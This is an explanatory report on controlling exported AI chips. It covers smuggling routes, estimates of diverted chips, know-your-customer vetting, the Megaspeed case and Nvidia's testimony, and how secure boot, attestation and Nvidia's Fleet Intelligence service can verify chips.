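# Controlling AI chips after export through hardware security, partner vetting and location checks

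## How exported AI chips change hands and escape control

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get government permission before sending certain high-performance processors to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It gives permission by issuing an export license, which covers a particular export and often sets conditions on who may use the item, where and for what. The main target is China, where the US government wants to limit the computing power available for advanced AI. Most of the controlled chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which originally drew images on screens and now train and run AI models. Nearly every known smuggling case involves GPUs designed by Nvidia, an American company.

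The present controls began on October 7, 2022 (BIS, 2023). They restrict chips based on performance, regardless of brand, and also cover servers that contain those chips. According to C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, license applications for China have since been denied by default (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules, but BIS required a license for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

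Export controls also cover other countries because chips pass through them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow. Buyers headquartered in the US or with a US parent company can qualify for an exclusion.

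### From designer to data center

An Nvidia H100 passes through several companies on its way to a foreign customer. Nvidia designs the chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a company such as Super Micro or Dell builds it into a server. That company may sell the server to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to a company that runs a data center or rents space in one. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that production outside the United States makes it much harder for American officers to notice a diverted chip or intervene. He adds that because the designer often does not sell to the end user, every further sale gives smugglers another opportunity.

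C4ADS notes that BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. But a seller has a contract only with the next buyer, and often has little more than that buyer's word about who gets the goods after that. Nvidia may therefore have no direct knowledge of where a chip goes after the server builder, and the builder may have none after the distributor. A company that later re-exports a controlled server from Malaysia to China is itself responsible for getting a license, but it may be a company that neither BIS nor Nvidia has ever dealt with.

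Two proposals suggest how much is missing from the tracking of exported chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommended making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

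Smugglers can supply a false end user, so they do not always need a gap in the paperwork. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake realty company in Tampa and sent Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. CNAS considers two smuggling patterns the most likely at scale. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider abroad, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export a portion. The second must be harder to spot, because the company has a working business and some genuine servers to show a visitor. Concealment can also be crude. Chinese sellers told reporters about shipments relabeled as tea or toys.

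The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under US export controls. The CNAS team searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips.

### Routes visible in public records

That openness leaves evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to map three routes by which exported chips escape control.

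Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes directly bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. These purchases are easy to miss because the chips are part of large orders covering many products, and the sellers are often regional firms with no established license to sell Nvidia goods. In one contract that C4ADS found, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, a model under export controls since October 2022, from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

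A second route runs through neighboring countries. Kondi identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each. A third method is to hide the buyer behind layers of ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

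The first two sums are tiny compared with the third. The totals almost certainly understate the trade, because Kondi counted only chips that the documents name explicitly and the university records cover about six months. These sources are still good evidence of how chips travel.

### Estimating how many chips reach China

The number of smuggled chips can only be estimated with statistical models. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has the closest match, a median of 466,000 chips with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's headline number is larger, 660,000, because it counts H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity in which newer chips count for more than one H100 and older ones for less. For example,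 400 A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents.

Feldgoise says the ten or more schemes exposed by prosecutors and journalists set a minimum for total smuggling. Epoch AI, whose own list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, is more cautious and calls such a tally neither a minimum nor a maximum. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two allegations, about Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of the listed capacity, and Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the true total almost certainly exceeds its list, since much smuggling is never discovered.

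Epoch AI then makes two calculations that should agree, since every smuggled chip must first leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The diversion calculation takes the number of chips reported as smuggled, reduces it to account for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that is reported. The estimated total is therefore twice the adjusted count if half of smuggling is reported, and ten times the count if only a tenth is. Epoch AI's central guess is that about 25 percent is reported, with a range from 10 to 80 percent (a note to the same study puts the top at 60). The guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

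The resale calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then scales up for chips that bypass dealers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers, that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips, and that about 82 percent of the trade went through them. Rough midpoints of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after scaling up. Before scaling, the low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends give 1.8 million, which is why the published ranges are so wide.

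For the two years together, the diversion side gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale side about 700,000. Epoch AI blends them into its 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its comparison with two earlier estimates, one by CNAS and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, looks like this in numbers of chips:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
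|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

CNAS's summary rounds its figure to a median of 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates agree, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and five of the same cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's calculation. An error in the shared reporting would affect all three estimates.

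Customs statistics offer a partly separate check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of the gap arises because China logs the country where goods were made, while Taiwan logs the country to which it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. The evidence that AI chips are involved is the price. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which the SemiAnalysis team considers far too much for ordinary servers. From these and private data, they conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended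 up in China. This power figure does not convert neatly into a number of chips.

Nvidia dismisses smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's, which is the share that matters for judging the controls.

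### Where the chip is, who uses it and for what

Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over a network. BIS (2026) moved to restrict this practice, known as remote access, in November. Grunewald (2026), who also helped build the CNAS model, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If this estimate is right, even perfect location checks would not address a good part of the problem, because the rented chips are where their owners say they are.

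Controlling AI chips thus means answering three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A chip's location can in principle be measured, but the identity of its user depends on contracts and ownership. Since November 2023, BIS guidance summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg has required a license for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. Such links can be slow to trace. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which banned Nvidia servers pass from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller to a drone distributor, and then on lease to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings.

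Use is the hardest of the three for outsiders to establish, because the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and it is the buyer who states the purpose. C4ADS lists a contract in which a university for ethnic minorities bought a facial recognition server, stating that it was for a "smart classroom". C4ADS finds this worrying given China's record of surveilling minorities, though the contract alone is not enough to establish how the university uses the server.

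A chip's user can also change after the sale. For example, a server in a Malaysian data center may get a new tenant without being moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule covers later changes of use even when the current holder took no part in the original export.

### How BIS finds diversion

According to Feldgoise, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures by companies, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared.

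Each source gives a partial view. Trade data can expose suspicious flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use such a gap to decide which border to watch, but not to identify the companies or individual servers involved. Tips and disclosures can identify companies, but only if an insider knows and is willing to talk. Investigators also hide tracking devices in some server shipments, according to sources cited in The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. US agencies have used such devices for decades on goods like aircraft parts. A tracker can provide evidence against a particular buyer, but only for shipments that officers chose in advance.

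A refused license or a canceled sale prevents diversion, whereas trade data and trackers mostly detect it, sometimes after the chips have gone. Prosecution punishes those responsible and may deter others, but it does not bring the hardware back. In the Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, while law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. Epoch AI says that detection is easier than interception because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments.

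Feldgoise thinks complete prevention is impossible and says the aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings so that fewer chips are diverted later. BIS has had limited resources even for that. In 2025, CNAS put BIS's annual export enforcement budget at $55 million and the probable profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million.

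## Vetting buyers, server builders and resellers before shipment

BIS cannot examine every buyer, so sellers do most of the checking. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks look into a buyer's identity, ownership and business before the chips leave, when refusing the sale can still prevent diversion. The main official text for AI chips is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025. It lists eleven warning signs, or "red flags", and seven steps to take with new customers. The steps are advice, and BIS does not ask companies to drop procedures that already work. Ignoring a red flag carries more legal risk, because a seller who sees one and ships anyway may be treated as having known about the diversion.

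### From first inquiry to decision

A seller starts by checking who the buyer is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that exporters usually collect a name, address, incorporation date, list of affiliates and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local business registry. For a new customer, BIS also suggests asking for the business license. It advises checking whether the company was formed after October 2022, when the controls began, and treats it as a red flag if a customer bought no advanced chips before that date or bought far more afterward. These signs will also flag many honest firms, because the AI boom began at about the same time. Stronger warning signs are an end user whose address is a virtual office or a law firm, a company with almost no online presence, and a home address on an order far too large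 for personal use.

A buyer's ownership matters more than its address, because a Chinese parent company triggers the license requirement anywhere in the world. Some exporters had begun to doubt this after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the requirement into a worldwide licensing scheme that January. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the requirement was still in force. It also applies to buyers based or owned in Macau, or in countries besides China that are under a US arms embargo. Genuine data center operators that already had such chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice. If a seller cannot find out where the parent company is, BIS treats that as a red flag in itself.

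The seller then checks the names of the company, its owners and its directors against government lists. BIS keeps several, including the Entity List, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List, and the Treasury Department keeps the sanctions lists. Commercial software can search them all and trace corporate ties through public filings, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that incomplete or outdated data will let a well-hidden buyer through. A newly formed shell company will not be on any list. Comparing addresses helps a little, and BIS flags any buyer whose address matches or nearly matches that of a listed party.

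A buyer with a clean record may still place an order that makes no sense. For example, a freight forwarder or a mail center has no obvious need for hundreds of AI servers. Electricity is a better test, because a power supply is harder to fake than a website. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data center confirming that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the equipment. An H100 draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 2,000 of them need about 2.6 megawatts before cooling. If the data center has only one megawatt free, it can't run most of the chips, and they will be stored or sent elsewhere.

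BIS wants extra scrutiny of data centers at or above 10 megawatts because a site that large could train AI models for Chinese clients. By the same arithmetic, 10 megawatts is enough for a little under 8,000 H100s. Checking whether a buyer has enough power for the chips works best against shell companies. It is much weaker against smugglers who run a real cloud business abroad, since they have the building and the electricity.

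BIS suggests an end-user certification that names every party to the sale, states the intended use and includes a promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Names, quantities and destinations should match across the purchase order, the invoice and any license. Once the goods move, waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts show whether they traveled as declared. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips this way because tracing every chip is not feasible. Documents can be forged. They rate both document tracing and the comparison with a buyer's line of business as low in effectiveness, meaning that a moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could defeat either one. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

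At this point the seller can approve the order, refuse it or escalate it for further inquiry. A red flag obliges the seller to ask questions but does not forbid the sale. If the seller finds a good explanation, they record it and proceed. Otherwise, under BIS's general KYC guidance, they should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS in a license application.

A chip designer can also step in when a server builder is the direct seller. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees on December 2, 2026, that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

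Vetting the buyer does little if someone at the seller is helping to divert the servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. They allege that more than $510 million in servers reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and one of the other two has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

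### What counts as knowledge

A seller's liability often depends on what it knew. US export regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. The law firm Hughes Hubbard saw BIS's May 2025 publications as groundwork for more enforcement based on awareness of a high probability.

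A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS calls this self-blinding and forbids it. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. Or suppose a reseller orders 500 servers, gives a freight forwarder's address and won't name the end user. If the seller ships without an answer, BIS could argue that it knew the servers would be diverted, even though it had no proof.

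What an exporter knows can also create a license requirement. Under BIS's catch-all controls, an exporter may need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train AI models for companies headquartered in China and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove*, Charles, a former federal prosecutor of export cases, lists what he would ask about an alleged diversion: what exactly was shipped, which rules applied at the time, whether the shipment needed a license, and what the people who arranged it knew.

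Holding anyone liable for diversion gets harder with every resale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without anyone's cooperation, but putting the company's managers on trial requires an indictment and usually an extradition.

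Lawmakers pressed Teter on Nvidia's inability to track chips after sale. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026), he replied that Dell does not know where all its laptops are either, and that Toyota trucks have ended up with ISIS. This was a fair description of the product, but AI chips are controlled because it matters who ends up with them, while Toyota can send a pickup truck to most of the world without an export license.

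### Approving a data center operator in advance

BIS can also vet a data center operator once, instead of leaving each seller to vet it for each order. It set up the Data Center Validated End User program for this purpose in 2024. Operators in countries where chip exports require a license can apply to BIS, which examines them before any chips arrive. Exporters can then ship controlled chips to approved operators without a license for each sale, which speeds up deliveries.

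Avellar and Grunewald note that the operator must also keep inventory logs and send BIS a report twice a year. Ordinary buyers do not have these duties, and general record-keeping rules require no such logs. For other buyers, BIS has license applications and export filings, which record how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it still has. An inspector at an approved data center can therefore compare the racks with a current list, which most other sites do not have.

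The operator writes the logs, so a dishonest one could ship out servers the day after a report and falsify the next one, due six months later. Advance approval suits large companies with much to lose and fixed sites to inspect. It helps little with the small resellers that CNAS and C4ADS found in many smuggling routes, because they have no data center to approve.

### Enhanced checks and independent audits

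Avellar and Grunewald want more thorough know-your-customer checks for sales that BIS defines as high-risk, such as orders that do not fit the buyer's business. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, parent companies, beneficial owners with their percentage shares, directors and senior executives, and the addresses where the chips will run. It would then screen the buyer and all of these people and companies, and sign a standard form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags. It would submit the form to an online BIS platform that does not yet exist.

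An independent audit would check whether the exporter did this work. BIS would accredit the auditors and decide when an audit is required, for example when a customer buys more than a certain number of chips within twelve months. Software would compare the audit reports with licenses and shipment records and flag any large customer without a report. BIS officers would review the high-risk cases. Private auditors could relieve BIS of much of the work. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough.

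Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks and compliance audits are both rated medium in effectiveness, meaning they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around them. An audit can confirm that an exporter asked the right questions but may not reveal that the buyer lied. Auditing also depends on exporters to report which customers have crossed the threshold, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason not to report them. The automated comparison with shipment records would catch some of these unreported customers.

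Know-your-customer (KYC) checks and document tracing both become much less effective after resale. A KYC check describes the buyer on the day of the sale, and Avellar and Grunewald say it cannot serve for ongoing monitoring. Only a few big distributors handle Nvidia's chips, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, so a chip designer can vet them well. But these distributors sell to far more small resellers around the world, whose records an American auditor has no general right to see. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore limit document tracing mainly to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS suggests that buyers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers, but after two or three resales the original seller has no practical way to know whether anyone kept the promise. Kondi concludes that companies should treat compliance as a continuing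 obligation and check the end user after the sale.

Vetting costs money, and some of that cost falls on companies that have done nothing wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Powers (2026) observes that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and calls for steps to keep the burden manageable. Exporters who get little guidance may refuse legitimate customers out of caution, or do only the minimum the rules require.

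### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with opaque ownership, bought Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and went through almost every kind of check described above. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It has not been proven that the company diverted chips to China.

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in about 2023. A committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had passed to an apparent shell company days before the review and had no reported revenue. Teter answered under oath that the review "did not find any red flags". BIS had not yet published its list of red flags for AI chips, but its general KYC guidance already called for exporters to ask whether an order fit the buyer's business. Under the 2025 guidance, a new owner of unclear origin and a lack of revenue would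 each have called for more questions. Since November 2026, a sale to a Singaporean company like Megaspeed would also generally need a license, so BIS would learn about the buyer before shipment.

Teter testified that Nvidia staff later visited a site in Malaysia to check the hardware and were told that they could not open the crates, according to the transcript cited in Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). He then put Megaspeed on Nvidia's internal no-sell list. Teter was certain that he did this in October 2025, but the Commerce and Justice departments date it to June, as did an Nvidia spokesman quoted in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Teter also said that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision.

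Citing Bloomberg's reading of Malaysian trade records, Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, which is after either date for the block. If both the block and the records are genuine, the chips probably came through another company or had left Nvidia's hands earlier. A designer's no-sell list covers only the designer's own sales and those of partners that agree to follow it. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. If that is right, Nvidia did not know how much its own partners had sold to one of its biggest customers in the region.

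In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and that US officials had said it did not need to cut Megaspeed off. But according to Teter, Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off in October because its staff could not look inside some crates. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses. It had also told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg.

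Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its statement of December 23, 2025, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and that there was no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia was refused permission to open crates, which weakens this defense somewhat because Nvidia could not confirm what was in them, but the refusal does not establish that the chips went to China.

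The official investigations have moved slowly. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, according to The New York Times. Stanciuc (2026) says the newspaper also reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors filed a new indictment. According to Charles, it charges three people with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Neither Nvidia nor its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a defendant. No court has yet tested the allegations about Megaspeed.

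### Huang's testimony and Nvidia's compliance staff

Nvidia's response to the diversion claims changed in the autumn of 2026. In November, it still said they had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports had raised further questions, which Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also acknowledged smuggling more generally: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

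Huang's main defense in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) was that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. The legal test is broader, because a company can sincerely believe a customer is honest and still have been aware of a high probability that it was not, or have avoided finding out. What the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when, could therefore matter a great deal. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this.

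The hearings also exposed confusion about who was responsible for compliance. Huang told the House that Teter had ultimate responsibility for it. Teter called it "a team and companywide effort" that he oversaw but did not head, and agreed with a congressman that no single person had been in charge. The two men also differ about the Megaspeed block. Teter says he told Huang "right away", while Huang says he learned the reason only between his House and Senate appearances. Sharpe Research, which compared the testimonies, concludes that the transcript is not enough to settle the matter. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the chairmen of the two House committees question whether Nvidia maintained even basic systems for complying with export controls.

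Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He says he had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive to whom he is not related, from late 2024 until about the end of 2025. Nvidia inspected and then blocked her company during that time. He denies giving her confidential information, and Teter testified that Huang accepted the block. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry gave Alice Huang a stern warning over possibly inaccurate declarations after finding too little evidence of an offense. It said it had not investigated her for espionage.

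Huang told senators that Nvidia had since created two posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, to help lead its existing export control team. The board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. A chief compliance officer could fill the gap that Teter described, but Huang did not specify in his written statement whether the new officer can stop a sale over the objections of the sales staff or of Huang himself. A board committee could help with such disputes because it does not answer to the chief executive.

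At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang partly conceded the point in his statement, writing that no company can stop smuggling alone and committing Nvidia to sharing information with the government. BIS would obviously want to hear about a refused inspection at a major customer, but in 2025, by Teter's account, Nvidia did not disclose how it responded to one.

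## Proving a chip's identity with secure boot and attestation

Nvidia's staff could not see what was in Megaspeed's crates, but a checker can identify a chip over a network once it is installed and switched on. A recent AI chip contains a secret key, which it can use to sign a report about itself for a checker in another country. This is called attestation. The checker can trust the report only if the chip is running its designer's own firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, so the chip checks its firmware every time it starts.

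### How a GPU starts

Every later check depends on the chip's root of trust. This is usually a small program in read-only memory, plus a few values that the factory sets permanently by burning fuses inside the chip. One value is a secret key that no other chip has. Another identifies who may sign the chip's firmware, normally the chip's designer.

The designer signs each firmware version with a private key. Only the holder of that key can make a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In secure boot, the read-only program runs first when the GPU receives power. It loads the first piece of firmware, checks the signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one, and so on until the GPU is ready for work. If someone has altered the firmware, perhaps to make the chip misreport its identity, the signature no longer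 matches and the chip won't run it.

The GPU also measures each piece of firmware as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short string of digits computed from the whole file, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A designer may have signed dozens of versions over the years, all of which would pass the signature check, so the measurements record which version the chip loaded.

Old firmware versions are dangerous because they may contain known flaws. Suppose version 5 has a bug that lets an owner read the chip's secret key, and the designer fixes it in version 6. Version 5 still carries a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. To prevent such a rollback, designers store a minimum version number in the chip, often in fuses, so that the number can only go up. Once version 6 has raised the minimum to 6, the chip rejects version 5. But an owner who wants to exploit the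 bug will not install version 6, so the minimum will not rise. A remote checker can still tell from the measurements that the chip is running version 5.

Secure boot checks only the chip's own firmware. The owner still chooses the operating system and programs, and a smuggled GPU with genuine firmware starts up normally.

### How attestation works

Nvidia provides attestation through several linked services. The checker first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU combines the nonce with its measurements, signs the result with a private key that should never leave the chip, and returns it with a certificate.

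The checker starts with the certificate, which certifies that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product. It verifies this certificate using a second one, and follows the chain up to a root certificate that Nvidia controls. It then uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent. Finally, it compares the measurements with the expected values.

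Those expected values come from a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, one online service stores these manifests. Another, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), fetches the right manifest, compares the GPU's reported values with it and returns a signed result. A third shows whether the certificate behind a manifest is still valid, so that users can reject a manifest signed with a stolen key.

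Without the nonce, a company could record a passing report in Malaysia, ship the chip to China and send in the same recording every day. Each check uses a new number, so an old report fails, and only someone with access to the chip's key can produce a valid one.

An owner can also do the whole check on its own computer. The command-line tool described in Nvidia's *Introduction* does this by default and offers the remote service as an option. A local check is enough for an owner who wants to know whether its hardware is sound. A seller or regulator would want the remote version, because they would otherwise have to trust the owner's report of the result.

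A regulator who treated every failed attestation check as tampering would accuse many honest operators, because checks can also fail for ordinary reasons. Nvidia has separate error codes for a broken certificate chain, an invalid signature, a wrong nonce, unexpected firmware, and a driver or firmware version that does not match the manifest. An invalid signature is a serious sign, but a version mismatch may only mean that the checker used the wrong manifest. Intel's own attestation service passes GPU evidence on to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Intel warns that its service issues no result if NRAS is unavailable, and that a long delay can cause the nonce to expire.

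### What a pass proves

Passing attestation proves that a genuine Nvidia chip answered the challenge and that its firmware matched a version Nvidia recognizes. That rules out counterfeits and most altered firmware. Each chip has its own key, so if Nvidia kept a list of which chip went to which buyer, a regulator could also tell which exported chip had answered. All of this assumes the key is still secret, because someone who extracted it could sign reports for a chip that was not there.

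Passing attestation does not show which country a chip is in, because nothing in the attestation report depends on location. It also does not show who owns the chip, because the certificate identifies the hardware and stays the same after a sale. The measurements cover only firmware, so they do not show what work the chip is doing.

The chip doesn't have to be in the machine that delivers the answer. A front company in Malaysia could receive the challenge, forward it to a chip in China and send back the signed reply. Nvidia's tool can take GPU evidence from a file instead of a local GPU, so that an operator can collect evidence on one machine and verify it on another. The nonce ensures that the evidence is recent, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Because forwarding takes time, the verifier can time the reply to set an upper limit on the chip's distance.

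Attestation is therefore most useful for export control as a basis for other checks. A location check or an inspection is more informative if the checker knows which chip it concerns. A location signal from software that anyone could imitate would be very weak evidence of where a chip is.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's main product for checking many chips this way is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data center operators. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and denied that its GPUs contain hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. According to Converge Digest, the service became generally available for free in May 2026. It is mainly a maintenance tool that helps operators with thousands of GPUs find the ones that are overheating, failing or sitting idle.

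An operator must apply to join Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia reviews the application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. The operator then installs a program called an agent on each server and enrolls it with a token, a kind of password. The agent collects temperatures, power use, errors and software versions, and by default sends health data to Nvidia's cloud once a minute. The operator sees the results on a dashboard.

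The agent is read-only, so it can report on a GPU but not change its settings. Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) is also open source, under a license that lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. This should reassure customers who worry about spying, since they can see what the agent collects. The drawback for a regulator is that a dishonest operator can change the agent too.

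Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that the agent is ordinary software on the server and gets its GPU readings through the driver. Someone who controls the server can therefore make it report a false temperature, machine name or level of use. The attestation evidence is the only data the agent sends that is hard for the operator to fake, because the GPU signs it.

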